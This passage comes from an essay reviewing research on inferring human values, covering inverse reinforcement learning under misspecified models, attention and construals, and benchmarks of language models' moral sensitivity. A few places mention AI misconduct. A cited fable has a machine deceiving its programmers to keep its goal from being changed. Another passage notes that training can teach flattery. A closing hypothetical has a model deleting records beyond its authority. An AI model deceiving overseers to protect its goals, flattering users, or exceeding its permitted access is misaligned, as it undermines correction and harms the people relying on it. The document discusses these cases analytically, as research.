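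### How fast the errors grow

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) examine whether improving a model of a person reliably improves the inferred values. They find that it does not in the worst case, but their results are more encouraging under certain conditions. They measure a model's error by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's behaviour, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of an action and the probability the model gives it. If a woman takes the mug 73% of the time, a model that predicts 70% has an error of about 0.002, and one that predicts 50% has an error of 0.11.

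In the worst case, a machine can be badly wrong about what a person wants even though its model describes her behaviour almost perfectly. Suppose a woman can set a heating dial anywhere between 0 and 1, and a machine sees her choose exactly 1 and infers that she likes a warm house. In fact she likes a cool one but has an irrational attachment to a tiny sliver of the dial around 1. The sliver is so narrow that it barely affects the model's overall accuracy, but the inference is about as wrong as it could be. Hong and colleagues proved that such a person exists for any assumed model and any set of observations, as long as actions vary continuously. The squared error in the inferred reward is then more than half the largest possible, so it can be arbitrarily large if the size of the rewards is unlimited. They think this is unlikely in practice because the person's quirk has to fall on exactly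 the actions that the machine happened to see.

The better result has two main conditions. The first is that the reward must be identifiable, meaning that if the machine had the correct model of the person, a single reward function would explain the data best. This sets aside the ambiguities of the previous section. The second is strong log-concavity, meaning that for any action, the logarithm of its probability, plotted against the unknown reward, must curve downwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount c. Roughly, if raising the reward of chocolate makes someone less likely to take an action, raising it further cannot make them more likely to take it.

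With plenty of data, the argument takes three steps:

1. Because the curve bends by at least c, a reward at distance d from the one that the machine infers must fit the data worse by at least (c/2) × d².
2. No model fits better than the person's actual probabilities. At the true reward, the machine's model falls short of these by exactly the model error, so the true reward cannot fit worse than the inferred one by more than that.
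3. Therefore d² is at most (2/c) × the model error.

The squared error in the reward thus grows at most linearly with the model error, so a designer has to cut the model error to a quarter to halve the guaranteed distance. The guarantee also depends heavily on c. In a choice between two drinks by the exponential formula with β = 1, c is about 0.2 if the drinks never differ in reward by more than one unit, so the model error is multiplied by about 10. If they can differ by five units, c falls below 0.007 and the multiplier rises to 300. At that difference, a person picks the same drink more than 99% of the time, so it is hard to tell from her choices whether her preference is strong or very strong.

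Ordinary behaviour can break the second condition. Hong and colleagues give a small maze as an example, and a walk in town can have the same structure. A path on the left leads to a park worth θ and a café worth 10 − θ, while a path on the right leads to a library worth 6. A sensible person goes left if θ is below 4 or above 6, and right if it is in between. A machine that sees her go left cannot tell whether she values the park a little or a lot.

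These conditions also make the result compatible with Skalse and Abate's proof that the slightest mistake about a person's discount factor may ruin the inference. Their examples rely on huge bonuses that cancel out. Such a bonus barely affects behaviour, so the curve is almost flat, c is close to zero and the guarantee is useless. Hong and colleagues' bound is useful only to a designer who has already ruled out rewards of this kind.

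The experiments left very little unknown. In three mazes, the machine had to infer only the value of a goal surrounded by lava. The simulated people either underestimated a 30% chance of slipping or discounted the future too steeply. In the video game Lunar Lander, the machine had to infer the position of the landing pad, and the simulated pilots either misjudged their engines or had stopped training early. In every case, the error in the inferred reward shrank as the model of the person improved. The pilots who had stopped training early stand in for beginners, but a real beginner keeps improving while the machine watches. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* notes that the usual models of irrational people assume a person's policy stays fixed.

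For their test on human data, Hong and colleagues had ten people from their own laboratory and institute play Lunar Lander. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, particularly when the landing pad was off-centre. The researchers trained a network to imitate the pooled flights and treated it as the true human policy. They then inferred the pad's position using a series of assumed models, starting with a near-perfect pilot and mixing in more and more of the human policy. The inferred position became steadily more accurate, and no small error in the model produced a large error in the position. This is good evidence that small errors in modelling real people need not have large effects. But the assumed models improved because they included more of the policy they were meant to describe. A psychologist who improved a theory of human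 piloting one bias at a time might not approach the truth so steadily.

### Foresight in real pedestrians and drivers

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, used more human data and a more realistic error model. Their data came from 52 people crossing a road on foot in one simulator and, from an earlier study, 47 people overtaking cars on a highway in another. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people add up rewards over the whole future. Kim and colleagues instead trained four policies that share one reward function but look different distances ahead, along with a network that uses the situation to estimate how much weight each policy should get. They then tested each method on episodes it had not trained on, measuring how often its top prediction matched what the person did next.

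| Method | Pedestrians | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, unlimited foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed limit on foresight | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Foresight varies between episodes | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Foresight varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Imitation, with no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

The improved model of people's planning predicted their actions clearly better than the standard one, but it made much less difference to the inferences about what they wanted. The reward functions inferred by the two methods had an average correlation of about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. For two runs of the improved method on the same data, the corresponding figures were about 0.80 and 0.87, so changing the planning model altered the inferred rewards only slightly more than rerunning the method did.

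This seems to conflict with the simulations, in which a wrong assumption about foresight badly distorted the inferred reward. But nobody knows the true reward functions of these 99 people, so both methods could be making the same mistake. The two tasks may also contain few situations in which near and distant rewards favour different actions. The estimates of foresight were also unreliable. On the highway task, the estimated change in a person's foresight near another car varied considerably between training runs.

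Imitation predicted best, but the pedestrian data show one reason to infer rewards anyway. Kim and colleagues divided the crossings into ten combinations of road zone and distance to the cars. People stood still more often than they stepped forward in six of these, but the inferred reward favoured stepping forward in all ten. A person waiting at the kerb wants to get across, but a machine that only imitated her would learn to wait, and might keep waiting even in a town without cars.

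### Options the person never considered

A machine can also infer the wrong values if it is wrong about which options a person noticed. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020), a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches her eye and she doesn't notice the cheaper, larger packet nearby. A robot that assumes she saw both packets wrongly infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

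Freedman and colleagues tested what happens when a robot is wrong about which routes a person considered. They used four simulated grids of 20 by 20 squares, containing lava and a goal. The simulated person always took the best route she had considered, and the robot had to infer from that route alone how much she minded lava and whether she minded long walks. Regret is how much worse the robot did, by her true reward function, than a robot with the correct list of routes she had considered. Each row averages 24 cases.

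| Where the best route appears | How the robot's list differs from the person's | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| On both lists | Leaves routes out | 0.04 |
| On both lists | Adds routes | −0.04 |
| On both lists | Leaves some out and adds others | −0.001 |
| Only on the robot's list | Adds routes | 0.23 |
| Only on the robot's list | Leaves some out and adds others | 2.06 |

In a typical case the regret was zero, because the error did not change what the robot did next. The first two rows cancel exactly. Freedman and colleagues prove that if the person would choose the same route from either list, swapping the two lists turns any loss into an equal gain. The last row is much worse than the others, and in one case the regret reached 24.7.

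In the case in that last row, a robot can infer the opposite of what a person wants. Suppose a person who hates lava knows only two routes, one crossing ten squares of it and the other nine, and takes the one with nine. The robot does not know about the ten-square route, but it knows two others, with three squares and one, and assumes she rejected them. Under the exponential formula with β = 1, the probability that she would choose the nine-square route from the robot's list is only 0.03% if she loses one unit of reward per square, but 99.7% if she gains one. Her route had the least lava of those she knew but the most of those on the robot's list, so the robot concludes that she loves lava and will lead her through as much of it as possible.

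The person's list of options was usually random in these tests, but Freedman and colleagues also tried one plausible human habit. The simulated person considered only routes that end at the goal, since people tend to think of a goal as the place to stop. The robot also considered a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal, and that one addition produced a regret of 0.67. The researchers suggest that designers should err towards giving the robot a long list, since it can learn the exact opposite of what the person wants only if its list omits the worse options that the person turned down. But a long list caused the trouble with the peanuts, so a better remedy is to find out what the person noticed.

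### Alice and the unlocked buildings

To infer what people notice, a machine needs some account of how they decide what to think about. Mark Ho and colleagues proposed one in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021), which appeared in *Nature* in 2022. They call it value-guided construal. A construal is the simplified picture of a situation on which a person plans. The theory holds that people choose a picture by weighing how well a plan based on it would work in reality against the effort of keeping it in mind:

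worth of a construal = value of the resulting plan in the real situation − number of things in the picture

Suppose a driver wants to overtake a car while a second car approaches in the passing lane and a third is parked at the roadside. A construal is her simplified picture of the scene, and its value is the average value of the resulting plan minus 1 for each car pictured. If she pictures only the car ahead, she may hit the one in the passing lane, so her plan is worth 40 on average and the construal 39. If she pictures both moving cars, the plan is worth 100 and the construal 98. Adding the parked car doesn't improve the plan and lowers the construal's value to 97, so she should ignore that car. In experiments with mazes, the theory's predictions helped to explain which obstacles people were aware of and could later recall.

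Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, brought this theory into inverse reinforcement learning. The standard method assumes that a person plans with a correct picture of the world. Their method infers her reward function R and her construal C together:

P(R, C | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R, C) × P(R, C)

The main example is Alice, who wants a cup of coffee. She strongly prefers a family bakery to a fast-food restaurant where she would have to queue and overpay. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only by cutting through an unlocked building. Alice does not realise that any of the buildings are unlocked, so she goes to the fast-food restaurant. An observer who assumes that she knows she can cut through would conclude that she prefers the fast-food restaurant.

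An observer cannot tell these explanations apart from a single outing, but may be able to from several. Suppose Alice goes out in three neighbourhoods. In the first and third, the bakery is inside a courtyard and she buys fast food. In the second, the bakery is on an open street and she goes there. Assume that 95% of the time she goes to the place she likes best among those she thinks she can reach, and that the observer starts with no opinion about her tastes or knowledge.

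| Alice prefers | Knows about the unlocked buildings | Probability of all three outings |
|---|---|---|
| The bakery | Yes | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.002 |
| The bakery | No | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857 |
| Fast food | Yes | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.045 |
| Fast food | No | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.045 |

An observer who considers all four rows gives the bakery a 90% chance of being her favourite, although she went there only once. An observer who takes her knowledge for granted compares only the two "yes" rows and gives it 5%.

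Rane and colleagues obtained the same pattern in simulations. The three mazes contained large blocks with pale notches that a person could walk through, but some simulated people took each block for solid. There were four simulated people, one for each combination of preference and construal, and each walked through all three mazes. The two methods did about equally well on the people who understood the notches. One person who did not understand them could reach their favourite goal without using a notch in only one of the mazes. For that person, the joint method identified the favourite, while the standard method assigned high confidence to the wrong goal.

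They also quote a bound on the harm from ignoring construals. The resulting loss of performance in the real task is at most

γ × |R|max / (1 − γ)² × mismatch

where |R|max is the size of the largest reward or penalty, and the mismatch measures how far the chances that the person plans on differ from the real ones, from 0 to 2. If the largest reward is 1, the factor in front of the mismatch is 90 when γ = 0.9 and 9,900 when γ = 0.99. A mismatch of 0.01 could therefore cost up to 0.9 for a person who cares mostly about the near future, and up to 99 for one who looks much further ahead, because errors build up over a long plan. But the formula soon stops being informative. Alice is certain that an open door is locked, so her mismatch is 2 and the bound is 180 or 19,800. With rewards between −1 and 1, no two policies can differ by more than 20 when γ = 0.9, or 200 when γ = 0.99. For someone as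 mistaken as Alice, the formula allows any outcome at all, and only experiments can show what usually happens.

Finally, 100 people watched replays of the simulated routes. They judged whether each walker had realised that the notches were passable, and which goal the walker preferred.

| Simulated walker | Participants who identified the preferred goal |
|---|---|
| Understands notches, prefers the near goal | 99% |
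| Understands notches, prefers the far goal | 98% |
| Does not understand notches, prefers the near goal | 70% |
| Does not understand notches, prefers the far goal | 98% |

The third walker is in Alice's position. Participants' judgements had a correlation of 0.97 with the joint method's inferences and 0.76 with the standard method's, though each figure is based on only four points. Participants had read in their instructions that notches are hard to see, that walkers might not be paying attention to them, and that each walker would take the preferred goal if it seemed reachable. The experiment therefore shows that people can use an attention model when given one, but not that they would have thought of one themselves. Even with the instructions, 30 people out of 100 misread the third walker.

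### Drivers who ignore the ice

In Rane and colleagues' mazes, a person either understood notches or didn't. Real attention also depends on habit and on what stands out. An orange traffic cone attracts attention whether or not it affects the route, and someone who learned to drive in southern California may overlook ice that a driver from North Dakota would spot. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) therefore added a bias term to value-guided construal.

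They first built a small driving world. Reaching the goal earns 100 points, hitting a cone loses 10, and hitting a parked car loses 100 and ends the drive. A car on ice slips sideways 40% of the time. From 125 drives by each of 1,000 simulated drivers, they could estimate fairly well how strongly a driver tended to notice or ignore ice and cones. They were less successful with parked cars, because the penalty for ignoring one is so large that drivers in the model attend to it whatever their bias, and the bias rarely shows in their driving.

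One of their tests bears on whether a machine needs an attention model or could use a suitable reward function instead. A simulated driver who ignored ice made 100 drives through a scene with two icy patches between cones. Banerjee and colleagues then fitted standard inverse reinforcement learning to the drives, allowing it to add a reward for driving on ice and to adjust the driver's randomness and discount factor. The best fit was still poor. The original driver crossed the two patches about equally often, but the fitted one crossed the first, largely avoided the second, and sometimes never reached the goal. In this scene, at least, a driver who does not see ice behaves differently from one who enjoys it, so the machine had evidence that its model was wrong.

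Banerjee and colleagues also tried the method on ten real traffic scenes from data released by Waymo, a company that develops self-driving cars. They recovered three biases about which vehicles a driver attends to, using the equivalent of 12 minutes of driving from each of 215 simulated drivers. However, they gave the machine the true reward function and asked it to infer only the biases. Rane and colleagues had inferred both the reward function and the biases, but in three tiny mazes. Neither group had a machine infer both what a person wants and what they notice in anything like a real street.

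### Reasons that nobody put in the list

All these worlds are small or tightly controlled, and the researchers decided in advance what could matter or go unnoticed in them. Freedman and colleagues listed lava, the goal and the length of the walk; Banerjee and colleagues listed ice, cones and parked cars. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that real settings have countless more features and that a hand-written model of construals like theirs would not be enough. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, similarly notes that lists of reward features inevitably miss things the expert cared about.

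An incomplete list can mislead even a machine that models attention. Alice might know that the buildings are unlocked but avoid the courtyard because her former husband works in one of the shops there. She would then go to the bakery only when it is outside the courtyard. Her three outings would be the same as before, so the joint method would still infer that she doesn't know about the doors, and a helpful robot would show her the way into the courtyard. To do better, the robot would at least need to consider that people sometimes avoid a place because of who is there, and that possibility belongs to a source model.

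None of these experiments tested a source model. In each, the reward is a number attached to a place, an action or an outcome, with no reason behind it. A test would need a case in which a person's reason for valuing a place can stop applying to it. Suppose one Alice loves the bakery for its bread and another loves it because her friend Tom works there. Both walk there every morning and know about the doors. Then Tom takes a job at a café across town. A machine with a perfect error model and a perfect attention model, but only a number for the bakery, would make the same prediction for both women and be wrong about at least one of them. Researchers could simulate this by giving one machine only the routes and another the routes plus what each woman says about her mornings, then comparing the machines' predictions for the week after Tom leaves.

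## What language models learn about values from text

Alice might avoid a shop because her former husband works there, a reason that a machine recording only her routes would miss. Language models train on vast amounts of writing full of such reasons, including novels, letters and advice columns. Their developers give them no theory of why things matter to people. Zhu and Lazar (2026) recall in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that until recently most researchers expected to have to program a moral theory by hand or learn values from people's choices. Instead, developers trained networks to predict internet text, then to follow instructions and satisfy human raters, and the resulting systems could discuss moral problems sensibly. This is the best evidence so far that designers can do without a model of human motivation.

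### Barnett's argument

Yudkowsky, Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had long argued that alignment is very hard. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, published seven months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Matthew Barnett (2023) asked what the model's success implied for their older warnings about specifying values. He thought GPT-4 should make them somewhat more optimistic.

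Barnett distinguishes understanding human values from having a usable value function, which takes a description of any outcome and returns a judgement of how good it is. A machine could understand values without giving anyone such a function, because it might lie or refuse to answer. By Barnett's account, MIRI's writers always expected advanced machines to understand human values, but thought it would be hard to obtain the function and, separately, hard to make a machine pursue the outcomes it rates highly. He argues that GPT-4 comes close to supplying the function, since anyone can ask it whether an outcome is good and get an answer about as sensible as an average person's. He does not claim that GPT-4 is motivated by these judgements.

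Barnett supports this reading with MIRI's own texts. Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called it a fairly realistic picture of AI and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett does not expect language models to fail dramatically at tasks like this.

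Barnett argues that *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* set no standard higher than an average person's judgement. This is his answer to the possible objection that a function only that good is too crude for a very powerful machine. Yudkowsky described the information missing from the wish as all the judgements the wisher would make, and an ordinary person already has those in his head. The device could have used GPT-4 to work out that the man in the wheelchair wanted his mother out of the building alive and unhurt.

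A year later, Barnett restated the point without relying on what MIRI had meant. He recalls that around 2015, many AI safety writers imagined a machine would literally pursue whatever goal its designers gave it, so a small flaw in the wording could lead to disaster. Language models, however, usually do what the user meant.

### The replies

Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligent machine to predict what people approve of. He said the earlier claim was that the complexity of values matters because designers have no reliable way to put anything into a machine's goals. Putting in even one yes-or-no fact would be risky, and human values contain a great many facts. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which the machine might need but which bring its inventor no closer to solving the main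 problem. He admitted that nobody at MIRI had foreseen GPT-4, so they had not worded their older explanations to prevent Barnett's reading.

Bensinger took Soares's quoted remark about extracting preferences to describe a programmer who finds the part of a machine's knowledge that represents what a person wants and connects it to the machine's goals. He thought the broom illustrated how hard it is to find any ranking of outcomes that a machine could maximise without doing damage, even if the job is small and the machine speaks perfect English. He also cited a fable from one of Yudkowsky's talks in which a machine built to produce smiles discusses its plans with its programmers. It realises that they would object to its altering people's brains, so it behaves reassuringly to stop them from changing its goal.

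Bensinger then asked what Barnett's function would add, since a machine could already ask a person. Barnett thought having the function inside a computer would be much more useful. Another participant explained that a person reached by telephone would lack the context and be too slow to consult about every decision, while a machine built around a language model could use the same knowledge to make its plans and to judge them.

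MIRI's 2017 research agenda, part of which Barnett quotes, supports both sides. It calls writing out people's full intentions implausible if not impossible, so Barnett is right that MIRI treated stating human values as a substantial part of the problem. It also warns that a system clever enough to work out those intentions might not pursue them, so Yudkowsky and Bensinger are right that MIRI had warned against treating such knowledge as a solution. This disagreement about the past doesn't affect Barnett's main observation that developers obtained a model that judges everyday outcomes fairly well without writing down why anything matters to people.

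A more technical reply is that a system's knowledge can make human values far easier to describe without making them more likely to become its goal after training. Suppose that describing human values from scratch takes 1,000 bits, and that describing another goal, which would lead to equally good behaviour during training, takes 990. If the descriptions can draw on a system's extensive knowledge of the world, they become much shorter, perhaps 30 and 20 bits. The difference is 10 bits in both cases, so if each extra bit halves the chance that training produces a goal, the other goal is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times more likely in both. Nobody knows the real numbers, and more knowledge could shorten the description of human values by more than it shortens the descriptions of rival goals.

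Defenders of Barnett's optimism doubt that predicting human wishes and acting on them are so separate in language models. To build the reward function for RLHF, engineers often take a trained language model and add a final layer that outputs a single number. The reward function therefore starts with everything the model has learned about what people approve of. The defenders also ask what evidence could show that a model only predicts human wishes and does not act on them. One critic of Barnett accepted that current models do care about people's wishes in some sense, but said that the difficulty was to make more powerful systems care robustly. By this he meant that a system would have no competing aims, would extend its concern correctly to new situations, and would keep it under much stronger pressure to get results. He named a testable result that would make him more optimistic, which is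 for developers to make models that users cannot trick into harmful answers, without adding separate filters.

### Whether the models contain a model of motivation

Suppose a widow writes in a letter that her sister has put her late husband's chipped cup in a box for charity, and the page ends there. A system that had learned only what cups cost would predict that she bought another. Connecting the cup with her husband, and her husband with her grief, helps a system predict that she drove to the charity shop and searched the shelves. Training rewards the better prediction, so it pushes a network towards something that functions as a source model, though nobody designs one. The network might instead learn thousands of separate associations between widows and keepsakes, which would often give the same prediction.

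Researchers can look inside a network for evidence of what it has learned. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews several such experiments. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network developed an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers altered this representation, its predicted moves changed. Gurnee and Tegmark found representations of place and time in Meta's Llama 2 models. Freire and colleagues caution that finding information in a network does not show that the network uses it. Altering the Othello network's representation showed that the network did use it, but a similar test would be harder for grief, which is much harder to define than a board position.

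In a similar experiment on motivation, researchers could train a simple program to detect, from a language model's internal activity, whether an object in a story matters to its owner because it is useful or because of who once owned it. They could then alter that activity and see whether the model begins to recommend an identical replacement for the widow's cup. If its recommendations changed in this story and many unrelated ones, the model would have an implicit source model that guides its answers. If they changed only in stories about widows, it would probably have learned something narrower.

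Language models can also learn to predict what people choose. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a version of Llama on more than ten million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than existing cognitive models. Designers who want predictions may therefore not need to write an error model. But Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, because an observer who could predict every bar of chocolate a man eats would not know whether he was right to eat them. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about arithmetic in *Discerning What Matters*. A system that predicted people's answers perfectly would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers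 smaller.

People use text to explain, regret and excuse what they did, so it contains information that their choices alone do not. But language models learn from many kinds of writer, who describe people in different ways. A physiologist describes the old woman as a body that has to regulate its water and temperature, and an economist describes her as someone whose purchases reveal her wants. Her friends would say that she misses her husband. Some critics of value learning object that a machine asked what she wants may answer from the wrong description. The physiologist is right that she needs warmth and fluids, but a robot that relied on that description would keep her healthy and throw away the cup. More accurate descriptions would not solve the problem, because each may already be accurate for its own purpose.

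The objection applies most strongly to a machine that learns about people from raw observation, and less strongly to a language model. Most people who write about a widow use the friends' terms, so a language model has a good chance of answering in those terms too, and developers reward such answers in later training. But Freire and colleagues note that language models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives, and that the values they express can depend heavily on how someone words the question. Even if a model contains the friends' account of the old woman, something has to make the robot use that account when it tidies her kitchen. Designers can try to arrange this by rewarding answers that seem right to them, but then they are relying on their own sense of what matters to people, even if they can't write it down.

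### Noticing what matters in a new case

The care-home example in the discussion of McDowell suggested that a system might recognise cruelty in familiar cases and miss it elsewhere. *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* (Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila, 2024) was an early attempt to test language models for this kind of failure. A weakly aligned system gives answers that are statistically satisfactory in common situations. Strong alignment also requires a system to understand people's intentions and predict the effects of their actions, so that it can recognise when a situation threatens something people value. Khamassi and his colleagues wrote scenarios in which the threat was not obvious, and showed that ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot missed some of the threats. These were examples rather than a systematic comparison with people, and newer models have since replaced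 the ones tested.

Kilov and colleagues made a systematic comparison. They complained that existing tests give models a prepackaged story in which an author has already removed irrelevant details and used words such as "steal" or "lie" to signal what is at stake. They divided moral competence into five abilities:

1. identifying the morally relevant features of a situation
2. judging how important each feature is
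3. explaining why each feature matters
4. combining these reasons into an overall judgement
5. recognising what further information would help

The first experiment used 12 published stories. Six models and members of the public answered questions about each one, and the researchers kept the best of the public's answers for each story. Then 590 assessors compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each of the five abilities. The second experiment used 12 new stories, with morally loaded words removed and relevant features buried among irrelevant details. The researchers added answers by professional philosophers and recruited 586 assessors.

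They analysed the results with the Bradley-Terry model, the formula developers use to fit rewards in RLHF. The public's answers score 0, so a model with a positive score did better than the public. The reversal was clearest for identifying relevant features and weighing them. A dash means no statistically significant difference from the public.

| Model | Identifying features: published stories | Identifying features: new stories | Weighing features: published stories | Weighing features: new stories |
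|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | – | 0.28 | – |
| o1 | 0.24 | – | 0.25 | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 | −0.14 | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | −0.35 | 0.18 | −0.34 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | −0.21 | – | −0.17 |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – | – | – |

By the formula, assessors would prefer GPT-4o's list of features to the public's 58% of the time for the published stories, but would prefer Claude's list to the public's only 41% of the time for the new stories. These differences are modest, but Claude's fall is large for this experiment.

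On the other three abilities, no model did significantly worse than the public with the published stories. GPT-4o was better than the public at giving reasons (0.18), Llama was better at reaching clear conclusions (0.20), and four models were better at identifying what further information was needed (0.16 to 0.22). With the new stories, the models did about as well as the public on reasons and conclusions, and Gemini was better at identifying missing information. The philosophers did no better than the public on any ability. Kilov and colleagues conclude that models may fail to identify relevant features but reason well about those they do identify.

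That conclusion fits McDowell's suspicion that a person who lacks the concern behind a moral word cannot pick out the cases it covers. But the published stories may have been in the models' training data, so the models could have lost the help of memory as well as that of loaded words. The experiment cannot separate these effects. A model's score could also fall because people did better, since scores are relative to the public's answers and those answers differed between stories. Keeping only the best human answers raised the standard in both experiments, so it is unlikely to explain the reversal by itself. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that differences in writing style may have swayed the assessors.

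All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, and Seth Lazar, who worked on that study, has since helped to produce two studies with more optimistic results. In July 2026 he and other members of the group published a larger test, MORPH-1K, in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026). They wanted to avoid both expensive human assessors and using one language model to mark another, since the marker would need the ability being tested. They generated 1,000 short moral cases and added three kinds of distraction: an unrelated emotional story, irrelevant details, or a chat history about something else. A model that recognises what matters should list much the same features of a case with and without the distraction. The researchers compared the lists using a program that scores how similar two texts are in meaning. For all eight models tested,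 distractions often changed the number of features listed, but the similarity between the lists stayed above the researchers' threshold.

Stable answers are weaker evidence than they may seem, because a model that misses the same thing twice also gives stable answers. Kilov and colleagues rely on earlier comparisons with people to show that models do well on the cases without distractions. They also chose the cases whose vocabulary most clearly signalled a moral theme, according to a dictionary of over 3,000 scored words. The distractions diluted that vocabulary, whereas the 2025 experiment had removed loaded language on purpose. A score for overall similarity may hardly drop if one item is missing from a long list. In the school example, a list that included the nickname, the laughter and the audience but left out that the boy was repeating a year might look very similar to the full list.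 The new test therefore gives good evidence that distractions alone do not impair recent models' performance, but it does not overturn the finding about stories without morally loaded language.

Zhu and Lazar re-examined another pessimistic result, from a collection of dilemmas called MoReBench. Philosophers had listed the points that a good analysis of each dilemma should cover, and the models' free-form answers had covered only about 60 to 75% of them. Zhu and Lazar thought this test was unfair, since nobody tries to mention every consideration in one answer, so they asked models to write lists too and checked how much of the philosophers' lists these covered.

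| Model | Coverage in its own list | Score for its free-form answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

In a further comparison covering 100 dilemmas, the lists from 11 models contained 5,748 items missing from the philosophers' lists, compared with 2,542 the other way round. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting those criteria raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

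These results make it hard to argue that language models don't know which considerations bear on a dilemma. But Mistral 7B, a small and much older model, covered more of the philosophers' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a high score may reflect familiar, general considerations more than discernment. A model that listed everything that could matter in a kitchen would probably include sentimental attachment, but the robot would still have to realise that attachment matters more than tidiness for one particular cup.

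Distractions may also affect a model's judgement even if they don't change its list of features. Zhu and Lazar cite an experiment in which irrelevant emotional text shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. The lists remained stable in MORPH-1K, which used emotional stories from that experiment. Perhaps models identify the same features either way but weigh them differently after an emotional story. A researcher could test this by recording the list and the verdict together.

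In 2026 Haas and colleagues published a roadmap for testing moral competence that explains why no single result is likely to settle whether a model has it. Freire and colleagues summarise three problems it raises. A model may reproduce moral reasoning from its training data without working through the case, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. Moral judgement also depends on many interacting considerations, including some that are not moral, and a model can answer from a variety of moral perspectives. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) responds to the facsimile problem by proposing to check a model's judgements for certain structural conditions before comparing them with human judgements. A good facsimile may be enough for a designer who wants useful advice about a familiar dilemma, but it becomes a liability when a new case is worded like an old one but has different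 stakes.

### Beauty ratings and bodily feelings

A model could also judge something people value correctly but be wrong about why they value it. *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2026) tests for this mismatch in judgements of beauty. In an earlier study, more than 500 people rated 347 pictures for beauty on a nine-point scale and reported their emotions and what they felt in seven parts of the body. Abe and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash the same questions.

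The models rated pictures about a point higher than people did, but their average ratings rose and fell with the human average almost exactly. The models' average ratings were also closer to the human average than a typical person's ratings were. For both people and models, admiration and joy increased with beauty, while disgust and anxiety decreased. Models also strongly associated awe with beauty, but people's answers showed no significant link.

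The models' answers about the body were quite different from people's. People reported stronger sensations in the upper abdomen for pictures they rated more beautiful, and beauty was not significantly linked to sensations in any other part of the body. Most of the models' answers lacked that link and instead connected beauty with weaker sensations in the hands and feet. People reported feeling arousing pictures in the lower abdomen, whereas models often associated arousal with the whole body.

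Abe and colleagues suggest that text may contain too little about these sensations, or that developers' later training may have distorted the answers. The first explanation is plausible, since people who write about admiring a landscape rarely describe what they feel in their stomachs. It also limits Heylighen's view that models absorb human values from text, because they can absorb only what people write down. However, the models answered the same questions as people, so their answers may reflect how a model responds when asked about its own body. Asking the models to predict what people would report might have matched people's answers more closely.

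The mismatch hardly matters when choosing a picture that most people will like. It might matter if a person's bodily state changed what they wanted to look at, as thirst changes how much an animal values water. For example, a robot decorating a hospital room might choose a picture with a high average rating that makes a nauseous patient feel worse. Abe and colleagues did not test such cases, so models might be able to handle them using what patients have written.

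### Knowing and acting

Zhu and Lazar's results show a gap between what a model can list and what it uses. Llama 3.2 3B covered 81% of the philosophers' points when it wrote a list, but only 54% in its free-form answers. Some of this gap is harmless, since a good answer can leave points out. Kilov and colleagues (2025) cite other research in which models discussed moral concepts well but did not apply them consistently when making decisions. Later training can widen the gap by rewarding a system for finishing tasks or for pleasing its raters, which can teach it to flatter.

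The gap has more serious consequences when a system can act without asking anyone. Suppose a company asks a model to clear out its old files, and the model also deletes records it had no authority to touch. Yudkowsky and Bensinger could cite this as an example of their point if the model knew it lacked that authority. But a system can also overstep a limit because it misunderstands what people set the limit to prevent, and then it needs to understand their reasons better.

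An evaluator could tell these explanations apart by describing each possible action to the model in a separate conversation and asking whether the instructions allow it. The evaluator would then give the model the task and record what it did. If the model had correctly identified most of the forbidden actions it took as forbidden, a better model of human motivation would do little to restrain it. If it had judged most of them to be allowed, teaching it why the limits exist might help.

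## Evidence from systems trained on clicks and ratings

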